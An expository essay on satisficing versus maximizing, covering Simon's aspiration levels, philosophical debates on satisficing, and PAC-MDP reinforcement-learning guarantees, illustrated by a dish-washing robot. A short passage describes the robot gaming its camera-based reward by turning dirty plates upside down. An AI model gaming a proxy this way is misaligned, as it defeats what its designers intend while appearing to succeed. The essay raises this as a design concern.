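# Satisficing and optimal behaviour in agents: what guarantees of bounded suboptimality promise, and why a designer might want them

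## What does it mean for an agent to accept less than the best?

Satisficing is choosing an option that meets a standard of adequacy, without requiring the best one. A maximizer, by contrast, picks the option with the highest expected score. The word "satisficing" is a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It comes from Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, who used it to describe how people and firms decide when they cannot work out what would be best. Economists, moral philosophers and designers of artificial agents have all taken up the word, but in different senses. Some use it for an agent that would take the best option if it could find it, and others for an agent that would pass over the best option even when it knows which one that is.

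### A robot at the sink

Researchers who study artificial agents usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

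A kitchen robot has ten dirty plates. The state is the number of plates still to wash. The robot can scrub a plate, which gets it clean 95% of the time, or rinse it, which works 80% of the time. Either way, it then moves on to the next plate, and it earns one point for each plate that comes out clean. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy, written V, is the expected total reward from a state when the agent follows that policy. With all ten plates left, scrubbing everything has a value of 9.5 and rinsing everything has a value of 8. Scrubbing k plates and rinsing the rest has a value of 8 + 0.15k. The optimal value, V*, is the value of the best policy, which is 9.5 here.

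In larger tasks there are far too many policies to list, and methods for finding V* rely on a recursion:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. With n plates left, the formula gives V*(n) = 0.95 + V*(n − 1), so V*(n) = 0.95n. The second term doesn't affect the robot's choice here, because scrubbing one plate has no effect on the next. If scrubbing used up hot water, the state would have to include the water left in the tank, and the robot might do better to rinse the first plates and save the water for the greasy ones.

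The points need not match what the robot's owner cares about. We can call the score the designer gives the agent the proxy objective, U, and what the designer wants the intended objective, W. Suppose U is the number of white plates counted by a camera over the drying rack. W is harder to write down. It includes having plates that are fit to eat from, breaking none of them, and keeping water off the floor. As long as the robot can only scrub or rinse, raising U tends to raise W too. Once the robot finds a way to raise the count without washing anything, it can increase U without increasing W.

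### Simon's house seller

Simon's idea goes back to his 1947 book on how organizations decide, *Administrative Behavior*. In it, he argued that people never know all the consequences of an action and think of only a few of the possible actions. He published the formal model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and introduced the word "satisfice" in a 1956 paper.

Textbook rationality, as Simon's 1955 article describes it, requires a chooser to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each action will lead to or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He therefore replaced the full scale of payoffs with a crude one that has two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might consider $15,000 or more satisfactory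 and anything less unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible results all fall inside that set. When options turn up one at a time, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one.

This can save a lot of work. Simon tried a procedure of this general kind on two middle-game chess positions. There are roughly 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player. Looking only for a clearly good move reduced the number to examine to fewer than 100.

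Although $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory, Simon gave two reasons for rating prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A seller often gets offers in sequence and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller never chooses between the two prices. And if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a two-valued scale may approximate the true one fairly well.

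The aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. If no buyer meets a seller's standard, the seller lowers it until one does. A more persistent seller would keep the standard and look for more buyers.

Simon's appendix shows how the seller could set the acceptance price rationally. The best acceptance price for today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today and the seller sets every later acceptance price optimally. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller accepts any offer, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half of day-two offers are above that price, and they average $17,500. The seller refuses the other half and expects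 $15,000 on day three. The expected price from day two is therefore $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for day one.

So a threshold can be the output of a maximizing calculation. But the calculation needs virtually complete information about future offers, which an ordinary seller does not have. Such a seller starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in, without computing any probabilities. Simon considered this lack of information central. People generally don't know what further search would cost or bring them, and simple rules are useful for that reason.

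### Three reasons for ending below the optimum

An agent may fall short because it cannot find the best option. Simon's chess player is in this position, as is anyone who does not know all the options. The philosopher Tucker uses "submaximizing" for choosing a worse option than another one available to the agent. Tucker reports a consensus that when agents do not know all their options, it is appropriate for them to take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough.

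An agent may also stop searching because looking further would cost more than it gains. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) says to stop when the probability of finding something better, multiplied by what finding it would be worth, is less than the cost of searching further. A seller with a one-in-four chance of getting $2,000 more, at a cost of $600 in further weeks on the market, expects to lose $100 by waiting and should sell. The seller gets less than the highest price obtainable but is still maximizing once search costs are counted.

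The agent may also have a decision rule that accepts less than the best. This is the only case in which the suboptimality is deliberate, since the rule would allow another choice even if the agent knew the best option and could take it without extra effort.

For the most part, Simon's satisficer is an agent that cannot find the optimum. In a later paper, quoted by the philosopher Michael Slote, Simon wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration level "will choose the best of those known to be available." Such a firm does not settle for a good enough option when it knows it can have a better one. Much of the confusion about satisficing comes from treating Simon's argument for satisficing under limited knowledge as an argument for knowingly turning down a better option.

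Deliberate suboptimality needs an exact standard, and there are four main candidates. The robot can illustrate each:

- Within ε of the optimum. The agent accepts any policy whose value is at most ε below V*. With ε = 0.5 the robot has to scrub at least seven plates. The theory of PAC-MDP learning uses this tolerance.
- Above a fixed threshold M. The agent accepts any policy worth at least M, whatever the optimum may be. With M = 8.5, four scrubbed plates are enough.
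- A draw from the top fraction q. The agent starts from a base distribution that the designer presumes fairly safe, such as the ways people wash up, ranks its contents by U, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. An agent of this kind is a quantilizer.
- A target value. The agent aims at a set expected score and treats overshooting as a miss too. To average exactly 9, the robot can scrub seven plates with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3.

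On a fixed task with a known optimum, the tolerance and the threshold can pick out the same policies, as ε = 0.5 and M = 9 do at this sink. They pick out different policies when circumstances change. If the water runs cold and every success rate halves, V* falls to 4.75. The tolerance then admits any policy with a value of at least 4.25, but no policy reaches the threshold. A bare threshold rule doesn't specify what to do in that case, whereas Simon's chooser would lower the threshold.

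Moral philosophers have a parallel distinction, which Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, draws between absolute-level and comparative satisficing. If things are far below the absolute threshold and bound to stay there, the absolute-level view requires an agent to do everything possible, just as maximizing would. The comparative view requires only some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement available. Above the threshold the positions reverse. The absolute-level view then requires nothing further, and the comparative view still requires its percentage. (Hurka's comparative standard is a proportion and ε is a fixed gap, but both move with the optimum.)

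### Can it be rational to take less knowingly?

*Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote, 1985) gives the boldest defence of knowingly accepting less than the best. In its version of an example from economics, a house seller accepts a good price simply because it is good enough. The seller is not afraid of failing to sell, does not think a better price would be too much trouble to work out, and is not so rich that more money would be meaningless.

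Even so, the seller would hardly refuse an equally firm higher bid, so Slote moves to cases where someone does refuse something better. Suppose there is a refrigerator full of free snacks beside your desk. You are neither hungry nor full, you are not on a diet, and you would enjoy a candy bar, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks many of us do this often and that it is not irrational. A candy bar is too minor a good to support much of an argument, but there is also a fairy-tale case. A hero with one wish asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero could have asked for more and would admit that more would be better, but sticks to the request when prompted. Readers do not usually think the hero is foolish.

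Slote's moderate person wants to be satisfied but stops seeking more at some point, so this moderation is not asceticism. It also differs from Epicurean moderation, which recommends modest desires as a route to a more pleasant life overall. Slote says that people who stop short of the best need not be irrational, but he does not say that maximizers are irrational.

Philip Pettit replies, as Slote reports it, that the hero may be worried about offending whoever grants the wish, or about what great wealth does to people. Such a hero seeks the best outcome on a richer view of what is good for a person, and so is still a maximizer. Slote grants that this will be true of some heroes but sees no reason to assume it of all of them. Pettit's reading is hard to refute because one can imagine a hidden benefit that would explain any refusal, but being able to imagine the benefit is no evidence that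 it motivated the person who refused.

A different reply holds that sensible satisficing is just maximizing with the search costs counted. Schmidtz partly agrees, finding it hard to see the point of choosing a worse option when the options are already ranked. For Schmidtz, satisficing makes sense during a search, because people have many goals at once. Someone who wants life as a whole to go well will not hunt for the best toothpaste. From that wider point of view, it is better to satisfice on most narrow matters, most of the time.

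Schmidtz denies that satisficing is the same as optimizing with the effort of searching taken into account. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first decent meal because it is decent. An optimizer may take the same meal, but only after estimating what lies further down the line and judging that it isn't worth the trouble of looking. Optimizing also leads to a regress, because finding the best point to stop searching takes a search of its own, which isn't worth the effort when choosing toothpaste.

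Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, and this seems to me the more damaging point for Slote.

Moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how they pursue it, so even someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty can satisfice. A person with small wants can also maximize, and the person who leaves the candy bar may be doing that, if they want little and already have all of it. The fairy-tale hero is harder to explain this way, because the hero admits that more would be better.

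*The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* traces the disagreement about satisficing to a more basic one about reasons for acting. It argues that satisficing can be rational if some of these reasons do not rest on maximizing value of any sort. Anyone who thinks all reasons come down to producing value will find Slote's hero puzzling, whatever the details of the example.

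### The objection from gratuitous prevention

Satisficing also appears in ethics. Classical utilitarianism requires people always to do whatever produces the most good, which seems far too demanding. Satisficing consequentialism requires only that they produce enough good. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of this view and argues that they all fail because each permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

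The robot could scrub all ten plates, for an expected score of 9.5, and then smear grease over one of them. The remaining nine are worth 8.55, which still passes with M = 8.5, although the smearing took extra effort and helped no one. A threshold separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones, so a robot that spoils its own work can pass just as well as one that stops early.

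One natural repair is to let people fall short only where doing better would demand a personal sacrifice. Bradley considers such attempts and finds them unsuccessful. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, offers a qualified defence of a version designed to meet Bradley's objections. Richard Yetter Chappell instead proposes a ceiling on how much willpower a situation can require, and holds that agents must do at least as much good as they could with the effort they actually make. This handles the greasy plate case, since the robot could have done better with no more effort. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, examines Chappell's proposal and is not persuaded. *When Enough Is Not Enough* drops both kinds of threshold and requires a sufficiently high ratio of utility to burden.

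Bradley is criticising a theory of right action, while Slote's lectures mostly concern what people may do with their own good, so the objection does not show that leaving a snack in the refrigerator is irrational. The objection matters more for machines, because a person who settles for enough is usually still reluctant to make things worse for no reason. An artificial agent has only what its designer put in or what training produced, and a threshold alone does not provide that reluctance.

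### The designer and the agent

The philosophical dispute concerns one person who both has the preferences and makes the choice. With an artificial agent, the designer has preferences over outcomes, represented by W, and the agent chooses using a decision rule that operates on U. A designer can want the best possible result by W and still build an agent that does not maximize U, much as Schmidtz's shopper satisfices about toothpaste for the sake of a better life overall. Such a designer need not agree with Slote, because choosing a non-maximizing rule can itself be a way of maximizing W.

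One reason to do this is that an agent that may stop at "good enough" can take less computation to build and run. Another is the gap between U and W. Suppose the robot learns to turn dirty plates upside down, so that the camera sees ten clean undersides. This policy scores 10, while scrubbing everything scores 9.5, so a maximizer of U will turn the plates over. An agent that accepts any score above 8.5 may either wash the plates or turn them over.

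## What does a PAC-MDP guarantee promise?

A designer who knows how often scrubbing and rinsing work can calculate V* from those rates, which makes a tolerance of ε = 0.5 easy to apply. A robot that has to learn the rates by washing plates cannot calculate V*. It has to experiment, and some of its experiments will leave plates dirty.

PAC-MDP theory deals with learners in this position. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for programs that learn to classify examples. A PAC learner only has to come within ε of the right answer, and it may fail to do so with a small probability δ. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) explain in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* that a learner needs both allowances because no algorithm can identify the optimal policy with complete confidence from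 finite experience, and noisy data can mislead any algorithm.

Much of the theory concerns agents that never finish their task, so suppose the robot moves to a canteen where the plates never stop coming. Its total reward would be infinite under any sensible policy. Theorists therefore shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay:

V = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

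If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this upper bound is 10. Always scrubbing is worth 9.5 and always rinsing is worth 8, the same as for the ten plates at the sink. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon because it is roughly how many future steps make much difference to the total.

### Counting mistakes

The standard definition comes from Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that judges a learner by how many times it acts poorly over its whole life. Let s be the learner's state at some step, and let V^L(s) be the discounted reward that the learner can expect from that step onward, given everything it has seen so far. The step counts as a mistake if

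V^L(s) < V*(s) − ε

Kakade calls the number of such steps the sample complexity of exploration. A learner is PAC-MDP if, for any ε and δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its mistakes number fewer than some polynomial in five quantities:

- S, the number of states.
- A, the number of actions.
- 1/ε, which grows as the tolerance shrinks.
- 1/δ, which grows as the designer demands more certainty.
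- 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon.

A polynomial limit rules out a learner whose number of mistakes doubles with every extra state. The limit on the robot's mistakes stays the same however long it works.

V^L measures the value of everything the learner will do from the current step on, including experiments it has yet to make. A single bad action is therefore not always a mistake. With ε = 0.5, a canteen robot that is about to rinse three plates and then scrub for ever loses 0.41, which is within the tolerance. If it is about to rinse four, it loses 0.52, which exceeds the tolerance. A step can also count as a mistake when the robot's current action is good. A robot that will scrub five more plates and then rinse for ever is 0.89 below the optimum while it is still scrubbing.

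The definition also allows some suboptimal behaviour to continue indefinitely. A robot that rinses a third of its plates, chosen at random, loses exactly 0.5 in value, so it can do this forever without making a mistake under the definition.

The definition also does not limit how bad a mistake can be, so losing 0.6 and losing 9 each count as one mistake. And since V*(s) is the best value obtainable from the learner's current state, a learner whose own actions have cut it off from the good states is compared only with the best it can still achieve.

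### R-MAX in the canteen

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed R-MAX, the best-known PAC-MDP algorithm, for a wider class of problems than MDPs, including games against an opponent. R-MAX treats any action it has not tried enough in a given state as if it earned the maximum reward. Programmers had long used this kind of optimism as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to justify it formally.

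Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse a version for MDPs. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what it is worth to take action a in state s and behave optimally afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown and set its estimate to the ceiling, 1/(1 − γ).
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest estimate.
3. If that pair is unknown, record the reward and the next state, and add one to the pair's count.
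4. When the count reaches a preset number m, mark the pair as known. From now on, the pair's average reward and the observed frequencies of its next states serve as the model of that pair.
5. Replan by solving Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) for all the known pairs, with the unknown ones still at the ceiling. (The hats mark estimates from data.)
6. Go back to step 2.

The canteen has one state and two actions. Suppose m = 100 and the robot breaks ties in favour of scrubbing. Both estimates start at 10, so it scrubs 100 plates, of which 95 come out clean. The estimate for scrubbing drops to 0.95 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95, where the 10 is the estimate for rinsing the next plate, since the robot still assumes that rinsing always works. Rinsing now has the higher estimate, so the robot rinses 100 plates and gets 80 of them clean. With both actions known, replanning gives 9.5 for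 scrubbing and 9.35 for rinsing one plate before going back to scrubbing, so the robot scrubs from then on.

By Kakade's definition with ε = 0.5, this robot makes 107 mistakes, on the ten plates it scrubs just before the long spell of rinsing and on the first 97 plates it rinses. The ten scrubbed plates count because the rinsing is already close enough to lower the robot's value by more than 0.5.

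R-MAX uses only the first m samples of each state-action pair, so it never corrects a misleading estimate. With m = 5, there is about an 8% chance that rinsing does better than scrubbing in the robot's samples. The robot would then rinse for ever and make a mistake at every plate. The guarantee allows for such failures, but m must be large enough to keep their total probability below δ.

The proofs can require a very large m. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for m includes the term (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, R the largest reward, and T the time that an optimal policy needs to get close to its long-run average. With ten states, rewards up to 1, T = 10 and a tolerance of 0.05 per step, the robot would have to try each action in each state more than 512 billion times. Strehl and colleagues accept that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for practical problems, and a practitioner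 can instead choose m to control how much the agent explores.

### Why optimism works

Brafman and Tennenholtz's central observation is that R-MAX always follows a policy that is either close to optimal or quick to learn something. If the robot's optimistic estimates are right, acting on them earns the reward they predict. If they are wrong, the error must lie in state-action pairs the robot has not tried enough, and the robot is heading towards one of those.

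Strehl and colleagues turn this into a theorem that covers any learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The theorem compares the real task with an imaginary one, which is identical to it on the known pairs but pays the learner's current estimate for any unknown pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, three conditions have to hold throughout the run:

- Optimism. In every state the learner's estimate of its value is at least V* − ε.
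- Accuracy. The estimate exceeds what the learner's policy would earn in the imaginary task by at most ε.
- Bounded learning. The number of times the learner visits an unknown pair or changes an estimate is at most some number ζ.

The proof looks H steps ahead, where H is long enough that anything later is worth less than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, H is about 30 plates. Let p be the probability that the learner visits an unknown pair or changes an estimate within those H steps. If neither happens, the real task and the imaginary one are indistinguishable over that stretch, and the learner earns what it would have earned in the imaginary task. By accuracy, that is close to its own estimate, and by optimism its estimate is close to V* or above it. Adding up the errors gives

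V^L(s) ≥ V*(s) − 3ε − 2p·Vmax

where Vmax is the ceiling on values. If p is below ε/(2Vmax), which is 2.5% in the canteen, then the learner is within 4ε of the optimum. (To get within ε, one runs the algorithm with a quarter of the tolerance.) If p is higher, the learner may be making a mistake, but it also has at least a 2.5% chance of learning something within the next 30 plates. A coin that lands heads at least 2.5% of the time cannot go on for ever without reaching ζ heads, and after ζ heads there is nothing left to learn. So the number of mistakes is limited, and it is proportional to ζ·Vmax/(ε(1 − γ)), apart from logarithmic factors.

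R-MAX meets all three conditions when m is large enough. Optimism holds because R-MAX assigns unknown pairs the maximum possible value. Accuracy holds because m samples are enough to estimate the known pairs accurately. Finally, ζ is at most m times the number of pairs, since a pair becomes known after m visits.

The tolerance ε affects R-MAX only through m and the precision of the replanning. The algorithm still picks the action with the highest estimated value at every step, so it remains unclear whether ε represents any willingness to settle for less.

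### What a smaller ε costs

Strehl and colleagues show that R-MAX makes at most about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error in the model takes four times as many, and the number needed, m, grows with 1/ε². The remaining factor of 1/ε arises because a learner with a tighter tolerance can be making a mistake even when its chance of learning something is smaller. One factor of S counts the states in which there is something to learn. The other comes from m, since R-MAX has to estimate a probability for each of the S states that might come next.

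Delayed Q-learning avoids the second factor of S by not building a model. It keeps one estimate for each state-action pair, starting at the highest possible value as R-MAX does. After m tries of a pair, it averages the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, adds a small bonus to keep the estimate optimistic, and adopts the result only if it lowers the old estimate by a set minimum. Each estimate can therefore fall only a limited number of times before it reaches zero. The algorithm makes at most about SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) mistakes. The bound has an extra power of 1/ε because a smaller tolerance makes each downward step smaller, so more steps are possible.

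Dividing one bound by the other shows that Delayed Q-learning has the better guarantee only when S exceeds 1/(ε(1 − γ)²). With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 that means more than 200 states, and with γ = 0.99 it means more than 20,000. (These crossover points are rough, because the bounds leave out constants and logarithms.)

Upper bounds like these may be higher than necessary because of how they were proved. To find how many mistakes are unavoidable, Strehl and colleagues construct a family of MDPs in which every state offers one safe action with a reward of 0.5 + ε and A − 1 gambles. Each gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except that in some states one of them does so with probability 0.5 + 2ε. Identifying the better gamble is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips. The learner has to repeat this for every gamble in every state,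 so the number of mistakes must grow at least as fast as SA/ε². The proof covers only a restricted class of learners and does not account for the horizon.

In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) prove an upper bound on the number of mistakes that nearly matches the lower bound. Their algorithm, a variant of UCRL, keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and acts as if the most favourable MDP within those ranges were the true one. It makes at most about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) mistakes, provided that each action can lead to at most two next states and the algorithm knows which two. The best previously published bound had the same dependence on ε but a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶.

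Much of the improvement comes from a sharper statistical inequality. The usual one requires as many samples for any unknown probability as for a fair coin. The sharper one requires fewer when the probability is close to 1, because the outcome then varies little from sample to sample. Probabilities are close to 1 in the cases where errors in estimating them do the most harm to long-run value.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no learner can guarantee better than this in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Their hard example has a decision state where every action is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one, except for a single action that is slightly more likely to lead to the good one. Before reaching the decision state, the agent spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps in a waiting state where its actions have no effect. If it is going to choose badly, every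 step of waiting counts as a mistake, as the ten scrubbed plates did in the canteen example, and this is why the bound includes the third power of the horizon.

Without the restriction to two next states, their upper bound has an additional factor of S. The journal version, *Near-optimal PAC bounds for discounted MDPs* (2014), gives a bound that grows with the number of transitions that have non-zero probability. The upper and lower bounds still match if each action can lead to only a few states.

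The table shows how each bound responds to a stricter tolerance and to a longer horizon.

| Bound | Leading term | Halving ε | γ from 0.9 to 0.99, same ε | γ from 0.9 to 0.99, same loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | × 8 | × 1,000,000 | × 1,000 |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | × 16 | × 100,000,000 | × 10,000 |
| Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | × 4 | × 1,000 | × 10 |

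The multipliers in the top two rows apply to the guarantees, and the algorithms may do much better. But the matching lower bound means that in the hardest problems, no learner can avoid the factor of 4 in the bottom row.

The last two columns differ because ε is measured in total discounted reward, which grows with γ even when the reward per step stays the same. A steady loss of c points per step adds up to c/(1 − γ), so a tolerance of ε permits a permanent loss of ε(1 − γ) per step. In the canteen, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the robot may lose 0.05 points per plate, which is why it could rinse only one plate in three and stay within the tolerance. If the designer raises γ to 0.99 and leaves ε at 0.5, the robot may lose only 0.005 points per plate and can rinse only one in thirty. The figures in the fourth column are so large in large part because the standard is ten times stricter, a change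 the designer might make without noticing. To keep the standard the same, the designer has to raise ε to 5.

A value of ε means little on its own. For example, if ε is at least 1/(1 − γ), no step can count as a mistake, so even a robot that does nothing satisfies the guarantee.

### Easier problems than the worst case

All of these bounds cover the hardest MDP of a given size, and most tasks are easier. Strehl and colleagues derive instance-dependent bounds, which depend on features of the particular task, for learners with some prior knowledge. The designer lowers the starting estimate for some pairs from 1/(1 − γ), and the guarantee still holds as long as no starting estimate is below the pair's true value.

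Suppose the canteen robot could also wipe plates with a dry cloth, and the designer knows that this is worth at most 8.9. Since V* is 9.5, another action will always look better, so the robot never has to try the cloth. For R-MAX, one factor in the bound becomes the number of pairs whose starting estimate is at least V* − ε, instead of the total number of pairs. For Delayed Q-learning, the corresponding factor is the total amount by which the starting estimates exceed V*, so even a modest improvement in the estimates reduces the bound.

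For R-MAX, a larger ε still reduces the number of samples needed per pair, but it also lowers the threshold V* − ε, which brings more pairs into the count. The worst-case formula does not include this second effect, so in a task with many nearly optimal actions the reduction from a larger ε may be smaller than the factor of 8 suggests.

Structure in the environment can matter as much as prior knowledge. If each action leads to only a few possible next states, R-MAX's bound shrinks by a factor of S, the number of states. In deterministic tasks, where a single try reveals everything about a state-action pair, the known upper and lower bounds match.

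### Learning for ever, or stopping with an answer

Strehl and Littman (2008) point out in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that the PAC-MDP definition does not require an agent to know when its policy is near-optimal, only to follow such a policy most of the time. The definition also sets no time by which mistakes must stop. Strehl and Littman argue that it could not, because a learner may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will need to experiment when it gets there. If the canteen uses its roasting tins only at Christmas, a robot with m = 100 could be trying out ways to wash them for two centuries.

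Earlier researchers avoided this difficulty by setting different requirements. In 1994, Claude-Nicolas Fiechter let the learner return to a fixed starting state whenever it liked, and asked for a good policy from that state. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh dropped the resets, but in discounted tasks they required a near-optimal policy only from the state in which the learner stops. Kakade's criterion instead applies to the learner's own behaviour throughout.

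Learning a policy and then stopping is now called best-policy identification. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines it alongside PAC exploration for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, H. PAC exploration is measured by the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε below the optimum. In best-policy identification, the learner decides when to stop and returns one policy, which must be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. It is measured by the number of episodes before the learner stops, regardless of how well the learner did during them.

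In the worst case, best-policy identification provably takes at least on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities can change between steps of an episode, and SAH²/ε² if they cannot. The same argument gives a lower bound of SAH³/ε² for PAC exploration. Halving ε therefore quadruples the lower bound under either criterion.

For a designer, though, the two guarantees are useful in different situations. When a robot practises in a simulator, its mistakes do no damage, and the designer needs a policy to inspect before installing it in a real kitchen. Best-policy identification provides that. When a robot learns on the job, the designer needs a limit on how often it performs badly. PAC exploration provides this limit, but it doesn't give the designer a point at which to take the finished policy and check it.

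Both guarantees concern expected values, but an owner might care more about the plates that actually come out clean. Strehl and Littman show that a PAC-MDP learner also does well when judged by the reward it actually collects. At each step, they take the difference between V* and the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, then average these differences over the run. If the run is long enough, this average loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the length needed is polynomial in the same quantities.

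Neither guarantee requires the learner to keep improving once it is within ε of the optimum. A stricter standard requires regret, the total reward lost against the optimum, to grow more slowly than the number of steps, which a learner can achieve only by getting arbitrarily close to the optimum. The robot that rinses a third of its plates fails this standard. It makes no mistakes in Kakade's sense, but it loses 0.05 points per plate for ever, or 50,000 points over a million plates. He, Zhou and Gu, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, give an algorithm whose regret after T steps is at most about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

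## Does an error tolerance make a learner a satisficer?

The canteen robot's designer has to choose ε and δ before the robot washes a plate. Strehl and colleagues describe ε as the quality of behaviour the designer requires and δ as how certain the designer wants to be of getting it. One could read the two numbers as what the designer prefers, so that a designer who sets ε = 0.5 regards a loss of half a point as acceptable, and the robot is a satisficer that works to that standard.

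A larger ε ends the learner's search sooner, much as a lower aspiration level does for Simon's house seller. R-MAX, for instance, needs only about a quarter as many tries of each action when ε doubles.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard connect PAC learning with satisficing in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. They published a correction to one of its proofs in 2021. A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state, in which each action, or "arm", gives a random reward with an unknown mean. The canteen is a bandit problem with two arms.

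The paper splits satisficing into two dimensions, satisfaction and sufficiency. Satisfaction means having a mean reward above a threshold M. Sufficiency means being at least 1 − δ confident that the mean reward is above M.

Suppose the designer wants at least 90% of plates clean, so M = 0.9, and the robot starts out treating every success rate for scrubbing as equally likely. After 21 clean plates in a row, it can be 90% sure that scrubbing meets the threshold, so with δ = 0.1 it can stop exploring. With δ = 0.01, it needs 43 in a row. With δ = 0, no run of clean plates is long enough, so the robot never stops exploring.

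The designer can ask for the highest reward or only for one above a threshold M, and can require certainty or accept a confidence of 1 − δ. These choices give four objectives, including ordinary maximizing, where the designer asks for the highest reward with certainty. Each objective can apply either to an arm's mean reward or to the reward on a single try, making eight in total. The difference between the mean and a single try matters when rewards vary a lot. An arm that gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability has a mean of 10, which is above a threshold of 8, but the reward on a single try is below 8 half the time.

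Reverdy and colleagues call PAC learning a natural way to capture one side of satisficing. The fit is closest for δ, since a PAC learner also accepts less than certainty. But PAC-MDP theory uses ε in place of M, and ε works differently.

### What the learner does with its tolerance

The PAC-MDP guarantee requires a policy's value to be at least V* − ε, so the optimal policy always satisfies this requirement. A maximizer that learns quickly enough therefore meets the guarantee as well as any satisficer could.

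R-MAX is close to such a maximizer, since it always takes the action with the highest estimate. With m = 100, the canteen robot ends up scrubbing every plate in more than 999 runs out of 1,000. It never rinses a plate just to save water, although its tolerance would allow that.

Loosening the tolerance only changes how much evidence the robot gathers before it settles on an action. If it tries each action five times and then rinses forever, it does so because it has wrongly estimated that rinsing is better. With a large ε, R-MAX satisfices in how much information it gathers, but it is still a maximizer over actions because it always chooses the one it estimates to be better.

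The guarantee also doesn't determine which acceptable policy the designer gets. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines best-policy identification so that any policy within ε of the best is acceptable. A designer who wants the robot to use its half point of slack to save water or handle the plates more gently has to specify that separately.

A tolerance for the returned policy also does not limit what happens during practice. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, show that keeping losses low while learning can conflict with finding a good policy quickly. In a kitchen version of their example, the best way of loading a dishwasher jams it once in a hundred loads, and a worse way jams it every time. A robot that tries to minimize its losses will rarely see a jam, so it may need about a hundred times as many loads to learn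 how to clear one as a robot that jams the machine on purpose. Designers who agree on ε for the finished policy could still disagree about which robot they want.

### Meeting every tolerance at once

An ordinary PAC learner may stay slightly below the optimum forever. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that many PAC algorithms stop learning, and so stop improving, once they have found an ε-optimal policy.

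Dann and colleagues propose a stronger standard, Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the learner is more than ε below the optimum must stay under a polynomial limit for every positive ε simultaneously. Suppose the limit is proportional to 1/ε² and allows 1,000 episodes with a loss above 0.5. The same run may then contain at most 4,000 episodes with a loss above 0.25, at most 16,000 with a loss above 0.125, and so on. A learner that stays within these limits converges to optimal behaviour.

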